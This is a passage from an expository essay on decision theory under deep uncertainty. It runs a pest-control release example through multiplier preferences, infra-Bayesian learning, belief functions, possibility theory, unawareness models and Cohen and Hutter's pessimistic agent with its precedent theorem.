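A more serious problem is that the set depends on how the agent counts models. Suppose the scientists replace M1 with 80 nearly identical variants, each with 1% of the belief. M2 and M3 now rank above every variant, so they enter the set first, and a β of 0.7 selects the old treatment instead of the organism, even though nothing of substance has changed. Treating near-duplicates as one model would solve this, but someone would have to decide how similar two models must be to count as one. Equal weighting had a similar problem when the bad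 state was split.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent avoid a sharp boundary. Their multiplier criterion starts with one reference model q and lets Nature replace it with any other distribution p, but adds a penalty that grows with p's distance from q:

value of f = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ R(p‖q) }

R is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, the sum over states of p × ln(p/q). It is 0 when the two are identical. The number θ sets the price of a departure, so a lower θ means more pessimism. The minimum has a simple form that uses only the reference model:

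value of f = −θ ln E_q[e^(−u(f)/θ)]

With M1 as the reference model, θ alone can produce all three choices, without M2 or M3.

| θ | Act A: old treatment | Act B: tested substitute | Act C: novel organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 54.7 | 60.0 |
| 50 | 40 | 53.4 | 51.4 |
| 5 | 40 | 37.9 | 8.0 |

When θ is 50, Nature's best response to the choice of the organism is to raise the probability of the bad state from 0.2 to about 0.56. This lowers the expected utility to 34, and the penalty adds back about 17. The substitute loses less utility in the bad state, so Nature raises that state's probability only to 0.32. Nature cannot lower the expected utility of the old treatment. As θ falls towards zero, distance stops mattering and only the worst outcome counts. In *Complexity and Misspecification*, Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026) describe this limit as maxmin expected utility over every possible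 distribution, and they extend the criterion with a term for the entropy of Nature's distribution.

The penalty can exclude unprecedented events entirely, because relative entropy is infinite if p gives any probability to an event that has zero probability under q. If M1 gives zero probability to a virus that kills the region's bees, no positive value of θ will bring the virus into the calculation, but if M1 gives it one chance in a billion, a low enough θ will let it dominate. A modeller might choose either probability without much thought, even though the difference is crucial to the result.

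Another approach uses stated confidence. Experts might say with medium confidence that M1 is adequate, with high confidence that M1 or M2 is, and with very high confidence that one of the three is. The authorities then decide how much confidence to require, given the stakes. Medium confidence might be enough for a release on one fenced farm, while a release across the region might require very high confidence and so favour the old treatment. This approach needs no probabilities for individual models, and it links the size of the set to what the agent could lose. But "high confidence" may mean different things to different experts, and overconfident experts produce a set that is too small at every level.

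| Method | What it needs | Organism | Substitute | Old treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of belief | Shares for all models, and β | β up to 0.8 | β from 0.8 to 0.95 | β above 0.95 |
| Distance penalty | One reference model, and θ | θ above about 58 | θ from about 6.5 to 58 | θ below about 6.5 |
| Stated confidence | Graded expert judgments, and a required level | Medium | High | Very high |

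Each method requires someone to choose one number or level. β is probably the easiest to interpret, since it measures how much belief the agent is willing to leave out. θ is in units of utility, and few officials would have a view on whether their own value is 5 or 50.

### Fear that every model is wrong

β and θ also respond to different worries. An authority may not know which of its models is right, or it may suspect that none of them is. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call the first worry ambiguity and the second misspecification, and give a criterion that separates them.

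They distinguish structured models, which have a scientific or other substantive motivation, from unstructured ones, which have none and only represent ways the structured models could fail. A government choosing a climate policy, for example, has a set Q of structured climate models but can also worry about distributions that no climate scientist has proposed. The criterion lets Nature choose any distribution, with a penalty for its distance from the nearest member of Q. If relative entropy measures the distance, this amounts to calculating the multiplier value for each structured model and taking the lowest.

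Suppose Q contains M1 and M2. The substitute's value is 56 under M1 and 44 under M2, while the old treatment's is 40 under both, so maxmin expected utility chooses the substitute. But with a θ of 20, the substitute's value falls to 39.0, so an authority this worried about its models keeps the old treatment, even though both models rank the substitute higher. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of the paper, prove that maxmin expected utility is the only criterion of this form that always follows a ranking shared by every model in the set. In their terms, it is neutral about misspecification. An agent using it can express doubt about all its models only by adding more models to the set.

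Certainty independence is responsible, because it rules out preferences that reverse when the stakes shrink. Suppose the authority with a θ of 20 tosses a fair coin between the substitute and a guaranteed 40. The possible payoffs shrink to 55, 45 and 35, and the mixture is worth 40.6, slightly more than the guaranteed 40. The authority therefore accepts a half-sized version of the substitute it rejects outright, because smaller stakes give Nature less to gain by distorting the model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues argue that a theory of misspecification needs a weaker condition.

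The reversal is sensible, since people who distrust their models often start small.

Evidence can also guide the choice of θ. Fudenberg and Mudekereza build on work by Giacomo Lanzani in which the fear of misspecification grows as the models fit the data less well. They give the example of a central bank that lets its currency float until a forecast fails, then fixes the exchange rate, and is tempted to float the currency again after a period of calm. Tying θ to how well the models have fit makes it less arbitrary, but can also make policy swing back and forth.

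### Soares's objection

Nate Soares argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that maxmin expected utility is not cautious in the ordinary sense. In his example, a player who doesn't know which of two boxes they face must choose between a gamble and a sure gain.

| | Gamble | Sure gain |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,300 (average $3) | $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,500 (average $5) | $10 |

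The player knows the odds inside each box but doesn't know how likely each box is. If dollars measure utility, the lowest expected value is $3 for the gamble and $2 for the sure gain. The supposedly pessimistic player therefore takes the gamble and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. An expected utility maximiser would take the sure gain unless they thought Box 1 had a probability above 5/6.

As the example shows, maxmin expected utility is pessimistic about which model is true, but within each model it treats known odds exactly as expected utility does. The player chooses the gamble only because they trust those odds completely, and few real gambles have odds known that precisely. If the set also included a model with a 0.999% chance of winning rather than 1%, the gamble in Box 1 would be worth slightly less than $2, and the player would take the sure gain.

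Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. If losing $1,000 would ruin someone, they should give that loss a very low utility, and maximising expected utility will then lead them to avoid the gamble. The multiplier criterion partly supports this, because with a single reference model it ranks acts exactly as an expected utility maximiser would after replacing each utility u with −e^(−u/θ). But changing the utilities cannot reproduce the usual choices in Ellsberg's urns, because all the bets have the same prizes. Soares would have to call those choices a mistake, or attribute them to a belief that someone has rigged the urn against the player.

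In another of Soares's examples, a tennis match has already finished, and the agent has a logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won but has not worked out whether it is true. If the agent's set of probabilities that Anabel won contains only 0 and 1, it will refuse a bet on either player, even at a billion to one. The set is too wide to be useful. However, the example leaves out hedging. If the agent can toss a fair coin to decide which player to back, it has an even chance of winning under both probabilities, so under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule it should accept the bet.

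Soares's remaining complaint, which is harder to answer, is that somebody has to decide which uncertainty gets the pessimistic treatment, and the agent must then play defensively "no matter how hard nature tries to do them favors." The claim about defensive play is true of a set that never shrinks, but it is too strong for a set fixed by β, since two good seasons were enough to change the most cautious authority's choice.

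### The infra-Bayesian reply

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that combines a prior with worst-case reasoning. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa start from the problem that the world is more complex than any agent in it, so none of the agent's hypotheses can describe the world completely. The agent can still hope to learn some of the world's properties. A hypothesis in their theory is therefore a set of distributions that share a property, such as "every other bit is a 0", and leaves everything else unspecified.

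The agent has a prior over such hypotheses. It values a policy by finding the worst case within each hypothesis and averaging those worst cases, weighted by the prior. The reply to Soares is that the agent learns which hypotheses hold, and assumes the worst only about what those hypotheses leave open and no amount of experience could settle.

Suppose the authorities consider two hypotheses about the seasons. The first caps the probability of a bad season at 0.2, and the second puts no constraint on the probabilities. Under the first, the worst case for the organism is an 80% chance of a middling season and a 20% chance of a bad one, which gives an expected value of 48. The substitute gets 46 and the old treatment 40. Under the second, each option is valued at its worst outcome, which is 0 for the organism, 30 for the substitute and 40 for the old treatment.

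| Weight on the first hypothesis | Act A: old treatment | Act B: tested substitute | Act C: novel organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 45.8 | 47.5 |

As the weight on the first hypothesis rises, the authorities move from the old treatment to the substitute and then to the organism. They never assume a good season, because neither hypothesis guarantees one.

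Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, show how well such an agent can learn. They count a hypothesis as true if the world always behaves in a way the hypothesis allows, so several can be true at once. They compare the agent's total reward with the best worst-case reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. If an agent does well by this measure on every hypothesis, its average reward will approach or exceed the highest guarantee among the true hypotheses, so it also benefits from a favorable world. If both hypotheses about the seasons are true, the highest guarantee is 48 rather than 40.

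For one broad class of repeated problems, they prove that the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the total shortfall is about ten times as large, and the shortfall per episode is about a tenth as large. The best earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power of the number of episodes. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they show that for some collections of hypotheses no algorithm can learn at such a rate.

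This answers the objection that the rule is always defensive, at least when the problem repeats. Suppose a player meets Soares's boxes thousands of times and has a hypothesis that Box 2 turns up at least half the time. If that hypothesis is true, the sure gain guarantees an average of $6 and the gamble only $4, so the player can learn to take the sure gain. In a single game with no probability for the boxes, the player would still gamble.

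However, this benchmark compares the agent only with what a true hypothesis guarantees, not with the best it could have done, so an agent can meet it and still miss higher payoffs. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes an experiment in which this agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities can change at every step in ways the agent cannot predict. The agent always pulls the second arm, whose payout probability never falls below 0.4, even if the first keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. Soares would presumably say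 that they are conceding the point.

A second experiment measures the regret this caution causes, meaning the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true world. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The better arm occasionally loses 1,000 in a risky world but never in a safe one. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but none over whether the world is safe.

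| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds it does about a hundred times worse. The arms differ by 0.4 in expected reward per pull, so a regret of 39.6 equals pulling the worse arm about 99 times.

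The Bayesian that failed also had an unusually bad prior. The reported figures imply that one pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, compared with a gain of 0.4 from the better arm in a safe world. An agent that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid that arm if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. A Bayesian that gave the two worlds even odds would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent at the start. Worst-case reasoning is worthwhile here only if the designers might otherwise have put the risk below 4% when it was much higher.

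The infra-Bayesian reply therefore only partly succeeds. An agent can be pessimistic and still learn if its hypotheses include the regularities that matter. But in the trap experiment, the designers chose to give the agent no prior over safe and risky worlds, and that choice produced both the protection and the drawback. Designers still have to choose how large the set should be, now by deciding what to treat as unlearnable.

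The learning guarantees also depend on repeated episodes that all begin from the same starting point, as in Appel and Kosoy's problems. The authorities can learn about the substitute this way, one season at a time. But if the organism spreads and cannot be recalled, they cannot start a second episode from an untouched region.

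## Valuing outcomes that are only partly described

The authorities can release the organism only once, and they cannot fully describe what would follow. The rules discussed so far allow for uncertainty about which season will come, but assume that each treatment has exactly one outcome in each season. An ecologist may be able to say only that the organism's effect on wild plants will be between slight and severe, or that it will probably do something nobody has thought of. To compare the treatments, the authorities must then assign a utility to a set of possible outcomes, or to an outcome nobody has described.

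### Sets of outcomes with known weights

Jaffray and Wakker's *Decision Making with Belief Functions* (1994) gives the example of a television retailer who must decide at closing time whether to serve one last customer or leave for a concert. The retailer knows that 60% of customers own a cheap set, 30% a mid-priced one and 10% an expensive one. Customers buying a new set either stay in the same price range or move up to the next. So 60% will buy a cheap or mid-priced set, 30% will buy a mid-priced or expensive one, and 10% will buy an expensive one. The retailer has no information about how the first two groups will divide between their two options.

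A belief function represents this kind of evidence by giving each set of outcomes a mass, which is the probability that the evidence supports assigning to the set as a whole, without dividing it among the members. The masses give bounds on probabilities. Here, the chance that the customer buys an expensive set is between 10% and 40%.

The economist Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed a decision rule for such cases in *Linear utility theory for belief functions* (1989). Each set counts as a mix of its worst and best members:

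value = sum over sets B of m(B) × [α × (utility of worst outcome in B) + (1 − α) × (utility of best outcome in B)]

Here m(B) is the mass of the set B, and α is the weight on the worst case, as in Farber's method. Jaffray also allowed α to vary with the worst and best outcomes. Suppose the three kinds of sale are worth 20, 50 and 100 to the retailer, and the concert is worth 50. Serving the customer is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 37 when α is 1, and 70 when α is 0. The retailer leaves for the concert if α is above about 0.61.

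If every set has a single member, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If one set has all the mass, the rule is the Hurwicz criterion. If α is 1, it is maxmin expected utility over all the distributions that fit the bounds.

Jaffray and Wakker derive the rule by separating what the agent has probabilities for from what it does not. Within each set, they apply Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions for complete ignorance, so only the best and worst outcomes count. Between sets, they keep a limited version of Savage's sure-thing principle. The full principle holds that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome should not affect which act the agent prefers. Jaffray and Wakker require this only when the evidence settles the probability of those states.

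The full principle fails within a set. Suppose the agent knows nothing about three states. Acts with payoffs (100, 0, 0) and (100, 100, 0) have the same value, as in Arrow and Hurwicz's proof. If the shared third payoff rises from 0 to 100, the agent prefers the second act, because it guarantees 100 and the first does not. Jaffray and Wakker accept both this change and the initial indifference, even though the second act was never worse and sometimes better. They point out that a Bayesian is also indifferent to an improvement in a state with zero probability. The comparison makes their rule look slightly better than it should, since the Bayesian believes that the state won't occur, while their agent has no idea whether it will.

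For the pest decision, the authorities can put undescribed effects into a catch-all with its own mass. Suppose they trust the hopeful forecast, under which the organism's listed effects are worth 68 and the substitute's 56. The substitute's catch-all has a mass of 0.01 because it has been field-tested for years, while the organism's has a larger mass, m. If the catch-all's value could be anywhere from 0 to 100 and α is 1, the catch-all is valued at 0. The organism is then worth 68 × (1 − m) and the substitute 56 × 0.99 = 55.44, so the substitute is worth more when m exceeds about 0.185.

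That threshold depends heavily on α. When α is 0.8, the catch-all is worth 20 and the threshold rises to about 0.26. When α is 0.44 or lower, the catch-all is worth at least 56, and the organism stays ahead at any mass. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of these rules, reports Thomas Strat's interpretation of α as the agent's own probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. The review also covers a model in which agents become more cautious as ambiguity increases, but finds little justification for it beyond its ability to handle Ellsberg's and similar choices.

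### Degrees of possibility

Masses are still numbers, and an agent may have no basis for them. Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, offer a rule for agents who can only put outcomes in order of value and in order of plausibility. Each outcome x has a degree of possibility π(x), which runs from 0 for impossible to 1 for entirely unsurprising, and a utility u(x) on a scale from 0 to 1. The pessimistic utility of an act is

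min over outcomes x of max(1 − π(x), u(x))

The term 1 − π(x) measures how surprising the outcome would be. An outcome can make the act's value low only if it is both bad and unsurprising.

This rule can be applied to the pest table by dividing the utilities by 100 and assuming that a good season has possibility 1, a middling one 0.8 and a bad one 0.4. The organism's three entries are then 1, 0.6 and 0.6, so its pessimistic utility is 0.6. The substitute gets 0.5 and the old treatment 0.4. If the possibility of a bad season rises to 0.8, the organism falls to 0.2 and the substitute to 0.3, so the old treatment ranks first. When every outcome has possibility 1, the rule becomes maximin.

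In *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013) recommend this approach for decisions that the agent makes only once, because it bases an act's value on one plausible state instead of an average over many. In their example, the organisers of a lottery change the prize from a trip to the seaside to a trip to the mountains, which the player likes less. An expected utility maximiser values the new ticket below both the old ticket and the mountain trip. Under the qualitative rule, the change makes no difference if winning seems implausible, and the new ticket is as good as the mountain trip if winning seems plausible.

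This coarseness also produces ties. If a bad season has possibility 0.55, the organism and the substitute both score 0.45, even though a bad season is worth 0 with the organism and 30 with the substitute.

Comparing surprise with utility is a more basic difficulty. *Solving Multi-criteria Decision Problems under Possibilistic Uncertainty* explicitly states the assumption that the two scales are commensurate. In the pest example, somebody has to judge whether a bad season is more surprising than the substitute's middling harvest is good, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

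A catch-all with utility 0 limits an act's value to one minus the catch-all's possibility. With the original possibilities, the organism's score stays at 0.6 if the catch-all has possibility 0.3, but falls to 0.3, below the old treatment's score, if the catch-all has possibility 0.7. Undescribed effects therefore do not lower the organism's score until their possibility exceeds 0.4, whereas under Jaffray's rule with α at 1, any increase in their mass lowers its value.

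### Doubt about the agent's own utilities

Sometimes the outcomes and their odds are clear, but the agent is unsure how much the outcomes are worth. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, study this problem for lotteries over money. Their agent has a set W of possible utility functions, all of which rank more money above less but which differ in their aversion to risk. For each function v, the agent works out the lottery's certainty equivalent c(p, v), the sure amount that v rates as highly as the lottery p. It then takes the lowest:

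value of p = min over v in W of c(p, v)

An agent might think an even chance of $0 or $10,000 is worth somewhere between $3,500 and $4,500. If the agent is cautious, it will pay at most $3,500 for that chance.

The rule uses the lowest certainty equivalent across the utility functions, rather than the lowest expected utility, because a sure $3,000 is then worth $3,000 under every function and caution lowers only the value of gambles. In an example with two utility functions, the agent prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which the less favourable function values at $2,904. When both chances of winning are divided by four, the preference reverses, because the agent values a 20% chance of $4,000 at $535 and a 25% chance of $3,000 at $530. People in laboratory experiments often switch in this way, which an expected utility maximiser would never do.

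The switch is possible because a different function gives the lowest value in each case. If one function always gave the lowest value, the agent would behave exactly like an expected utility maximiser with that function.

This method is of limited help with the organism. It could help authorities who know how much income the farmers might lose but not how much worse a large loss is than a small one. But it requires every candidate function to agree on which outcomes are better, and the authorities may be unable to say even whether fewer pests and fewer wild flowers would be better than the countryside as it is now.

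### Acts that are too complicated to evaluate

An agent may also know every outcome, probability and utility and still find an act too complicated to evaluate. Valenzuela-Stookey (2023), in *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, models an agent that can evaluate only acts with at most N different payoffs. It brackets anything more complicated between two simpler acts, one that is nowhere better and one that is nowhere worse. The best available lower bracket is worth

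max over divisions of the states into N groups of [sum over groups of (probability of group) × (lowest utility in group)]

Suppose N is 2 and the authorities trust the hopeful forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They can simplify the organism's payoffs of (100, 60, 0) by treating the middling season as bad. This gives (100, 0, 0), which is worth 50. Treating the good season as middling gives (60, 60, 0), which is worth 48, so the lower bound is 50. For the substitute, the best simplification is (70, 30, 30), which is also worth 50. The upper bounds come from rounding payoffs up instead of down.

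| | Old treatment | Tested substitute | Novel organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected utility | 40 | 56 | 68 |
| Upper bound | 40 | 60 | 80 |

The authorities can tell that both new treatments beat the old one, because the lower bounds for both new treatments are above 40, but they cannot rank the new treatments against each other, because the ranges overlap.

Valenzuela-Stookey then considers how such an agent might choose despite its incomplete ranking. If a cautious agent cannot tell that an act is at least as good as some sure outcome, it treats the sure outcome as at least as good. It therefore values every act at its lower bound. This rule is a cautious completion because it fills the gaps in the ranking. Here it leaves the organism and the substitute tied, so simplification has eliminated the organism's entire 12-point advantage. If the good season's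 probability falls by one percentage point and the middling season's rises by one, the cautious agent chooses the substitute, although the organism's expected utility is still almost 12 points higher.

The opposite principle produces what Valenzuela-Stookey calls a reckless agent, which judges options by their upper bounds and chooses the organism. A third agent keeps its current option unless another option's lower bound is above the current option's upper bound. It would give up the old treatment, but it would keep the substitute or the organism if it were already using one of them.

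Small changes in payoffs barely change the bounds. An act with payoffs of 70, 31 and 30 has a lower bound of 50, compared with an expected utility of 50.3. Under Dong and Mononen's formula, by contrast, distinguishing 31 from 30 incurs the full penalty for an extra payoff.

Mixing acts, however, can reduce their value to the agent. Under the hopeful forecast, the acts (100, 0, 0) and (62.5, 62.5, 0) are both worth 50, and each has only two distinct payoffs. A fair coin toss between them has expected payoffs of (81.25, 31.25, 0). That is three distinct payoffs, one more than the agent can evaluate exactly, and the lower bound on the mixture's value is 40.6. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent never objects to hedging between equally good acts, but this agent can, because the combination is harder to evaluate.

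This form of pessimism comes entirely from the limits of the agent's calculations. If N rises to 3, the authorities value the organism at its full 68 without any new evidence about it. A computer or a patient analyst could raise N for them, but neither would help with an effect that nobody has thought of.

### A column for the unforeseen

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) discusses a historical decision much like the pest example. In the 1920s, Australia had to decide whether to release a moth that might eat the invasive prickly pear cactus. A simple table has one column in which the moth eats the cactus and another in which it doesn't, but omits the possibility that the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. The moth destroyed the cactus and the release turned out well, but some other introductions of biological pest controls in Australia did not.

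Steele and Stefánsson count someone as unaware of a possibility if they would need more evidence or reflection to include it in the decision. By this definition, an ecologist who has momentarily forgotten about plant viruses is unaware of them, and so is one working before anyone had heard of viruses. People can learn which kinds of situation tend to surprise them, even though they cannot predict what they will become aware of.

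*Beyond Uncertainty* proposes adding a column marked "??" to the decision table. According to Elmitt's (2023) review, the other columns describe events in as much detail as the agent can manage, and the last is a catch-all "standing in for a broad class of contingencies" that the agent may be able to describe later. In one of the book's examples, which Elmitt discusses, a policymaker is considering whether to reflect sunlight away from the Earth to slow global warming. If the policymaker can assign a probability to the catch-all and a utility to each option under it, and some basic conditions hold, they can maximise expected utility in the usual way.

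The catch-all's utility need not be low. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people responsible did not consider the greenhouse effect, which turned out to be one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower over coal.

### Inferring the value of the unknown from choices

The economists Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, show how an agent's choices can reveal the utility it gives to the unknown. In their main example, a patient chooses between an established drug and a newly approved one. Each might succeed, fail or have a consequence x, which means "none of the above". There are nine combinations of results for the two drugs, and four of them do not involve x. The value of the new drug is

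P(success) × u(success) + P(failure) × u(failure) + P(x) × u*(x)

The number u*(x) represents the patient's attitude to the unknown. A low value indicates fear and a high one excitement.

Adding the outcome x to ordinary expected utility creates a problem for inferring utilities. Standard theories infer them from choices among all conceivable acts, including one that yields x whatever happens. Nobody can offer such an act, because if nothing new turns up, there is no x to deliver. Karni and Vierø therefore allow acts to yield x only in states where at least one of the available options has produced something new. They prove that if choices among these acts satisfy fairly standard conditions, they determine both the probabilities and u*(x), once the scale for the known outcomes is fixed.

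Their approach also gives a way to detect awareness of unawareness. Suppose a patient would rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the old one, but takes the old one. This would make no sense if success and failure were the only possibilities, but it does if the patient fears side effects that nobody has described and thinks the new drug is more likely to have them.

In the pest example, suppose the authorities give the organism's catch-all a probability of 0.1 and are indifferent between releasing the organism and an option worth exactly 56. Then 0.9 × 68 + 0.1 × u*(x) = 56, so the catch-all's utility, u*(x), is −52. If they gave the catch-all a probability of 0.2 instead, the same indifference would imply a utility of 8. An observer who knows only that they are indifferent cannot tell whether they severely fear an unlikely surprise or mildly fear a more likely one. To distinguish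 the two, the observer also needs their bets on whether anything new will turn up.

Discoveries change these probabilities. Suppose the authorities give 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18 to the good, middling and bad seasons and 0.1 to the catch-all, and then learn about the bee virus. If they give the virus 0.1 and still leave 0.1 for further surprises, the seasons must share the remaining 0.8. Karni and Vierø have the agent keep the seasons in their old proportions, which gives 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The probability left for further surprises stays the same in this example, but it can shrink when a discovery leaves less to find, as when explorers mapped an unknown coast, or grow when a discovery raises new questions, as the discovery of the structure of DNA did.

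Steele and Stefánsson reject the requirement to keep the old proportions because a discovery can be evidence about possibilities the agent already knew of. For example, if the virus also weakens the organism's ability to control the pest, the authorities should shift belief towards the bad season.

Another limitation is that u*(x) is the same for every act. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, argues that people expect different surprises from different acts. Sceptics of COVID-19 vaccines feared side effects that nobody had ever seen, while sildenafil, when in trials for another condition, had an unexpected side effect that led to its use as Viagra. Vierø's model therefore allows the utility of the unknown to vary with both the act and the state. This makes the model more realistic but much harder to contradict. If the authorities reject the organism but accept an equally novel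 fungus with the same listed effects and the same catch-all probability, an analyst can always say that the authorities expect worse surprises from the organism.

Karni and Vierø contrast their approach with a model by Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which an unfavourable surprise is worse than any known outcome, and any act that could lead to one ranks below every act that could not. The authorities would therefore reject the organism if they thought it could produce unfavourable surprises and the old treatment could not, however unlikely the surprises were. This disregard for likelihood is also the main problem with maximin.

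### Whether the minimum is a neutral default

Knowing nothing about an outcome does not by itself require the authorities to give it the lowest utility, though doing so may seem cautious. Arrow and Hurwicz's conditions leave the weights on the worst and best cases open. Valenzuela-Stookey needs a separate principle to get from an incomplete ranking to the lower bound, and the opposite principle leads to the upper bound. On Strat's interpretation of α, using the minimum means being certain that the ambiguity will resolve badly. A defender of the minimum can reply that α expresses a policy for handling ignorance, not a belief. This is coherent, but the policy still needs a reason, such as that nobody can recall the organism.

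The rule also needs a minimum value for the catch-all. The earlier calculation used 0, the value of a bad season with the organism, because that was the worst entry in the table, but an undescribed effect could be worse. If the catch-all is worth −100 for both treatments, the organism stops being the better option at a mass of about 0.08 instead of 0.185, and if it is worth −1,000, at about 0.02. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, the catch-all has no minimum. Even the old treatment could have an effect that nobody has thought of, so the rule would rate every option equally bad and recommend none.

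Leaving out the catch-all and valuing the organism at 68 has the same effect as assuming that its undescribed effects will be worth 68 on average, just like its described ones. That assumption needs justifying too, and for an organism that nobody has released before, it is probably harder to justify than a moderately low number.

Karni and Vierø's method reveals how the authorities feel about the unknown, but a farmer who does not share their fear can still ask whether it is reasonable. Past surprises are better evidence for the catch-all's mass and utility. Suppose 8 of 100 earlier releases of pest-control organisms had effects that nobody foresaw, with an average utility of 15. The authorities could give the new organism's catch-all a mass of 0.08 and a utility of 15, which would value the organism at about 63.8. The catch-all's utility would then be an ordinary average, with no added pessimism.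 But this works only if the earlier releases resemble the new one and their effects have had time to appear, and the case for extra pessimism is strongest when neither is true.

The authorities can also calculate how bad the undescribed effects would have to be to change the decision. If the organism's catch-all has a mass of 0.1 and the substitute's 0.01, the organism still ranks higher unless undescribed effects are worth less than −64 on average. That is more than 100 points below the old treatment, a much greater loss than complete crop failure, which counts as 0. Ecologists may be able to judge whether surprises that bad are credible, even though they cannot list them.

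## Why a more complex unprecedented event requires more pessimism

Using a catch-all requires deciding how likely surprises are and how bad they would be. Cohen and Hutter designed a learning agent that doesn't need one. It considers so many world-models that, for any event within certain limits, one of them predicts disaster if the event happens. An agent that is pessimistic enough keeps this model in its set and avoids the event, even if its designers never thought of it. Under a simplicity prior, the agent assigns less belief to such models when the event is more complex, so it needs more pessimism to keep them in the set.

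### How the agent chooses

The agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it takes an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which serves as its utility. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. If r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it and so on, the value of a policy under a world-model is

value = (1 − γ) × expected total of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

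The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

The agent gives every model in its collection some prior weight. Before each step, it updates the weights and uses β to choose its set of models, as the authorities did with their three models of the growing season. It then finds each policy's pessimistic value, which is its lowest value over the set, and follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The collection can be infinite, but the set is always finite, because for any β below 1, a finite number of the most likely models have a combined weight greater than β.

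At some steps the agent lets a mentor choose the action. It always does so when every policy has a pessimistic value of 0, which is the only case of deferral that matters for the proof.

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee holds in a single history that never restarts, so unlike Appel and Kosoy's, it does not depend on repeated episodes.

### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter define an event E as a set of histories that each end in an action. The event happens when an action completes one of these histories. An example is "the authorities release a living organism outdoors". They prove that, for any event that has not yet happened and that the agent's models can recognise, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause it.

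The proof begins with a modified copy of the true world-model. The copy assigns the same probabilities as the true model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever.

No evidence from before E can change the ratio of the two models' weights, just as no glasshouse trial could separate the pure specialist from the model with an exception for open fields. Suppose the true model starts with 10% of the agent's belief and the copy with 0.01%. If evidence then refutes enough rival models to raise the true model to 50%, the copy rises to 0.05%. Long experience without E therefore increases the agent's belief in the copy.

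If the copy's weight is above 1 − β, all the other models together hold less than β of the belief, so the agent must keep adding models until its set includes the copy.

Once the copy is in the set, any policy whose next action causes E has a pessimistic value of 0, because its value under the copy is 0 and the pessimistic value is the minimum over the set. The agent therefore does not cause E, since it prefers any policy with a pessimistic value above 0, and if there is none, the mentor chooses the action.

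An unlucky run of misleading observations can still reduce the true model's weight, and the copy's weight falls with it, perhaps far enough for the copy to drop out of the set. Cohen and Hutter bound the chance of this using the reciprocal of the true model's weight. If the true model is correct, this reciprocal is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

The glasshouse trials show why. The authorities gave half their belief to the specialist model, so the reciprocal of its weight started at 2. If that model is true, the crop is undamaged with probability 0.9, and the weight then rises to 0.75, whose reciprocal is 1.33. The crop is damaged with probability 0.1, and the weight then falls to 0.125, whose reciprocal is 8. The average reciprocal is 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 8 = 2, the same as at the start.

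A martingale that cannot go below zero has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter explain this result, by the mathematician Joseph Doob, in terms of betting. If the chance were higher, someone could buy a share in the martingale, sell it once it had risen c-fold, and profit on average from a fair bet. The true model's weight therefore has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to 1/c of its starting value.

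The copy starts with weight w and can drop out of the set only if its weight falls to 1 − β or below, which means shrinking by a factor of w/(1 − β). This gives the bound:

probability that the agent is never the first to cause E ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is 0.0005 and β is 0.9996, the copy starts inside the set but can fall only slightly before leaving it, and the bound guarantees only a 20% chance of success. Raising β to 0.999995 raises the guaranteed chance to 99%.

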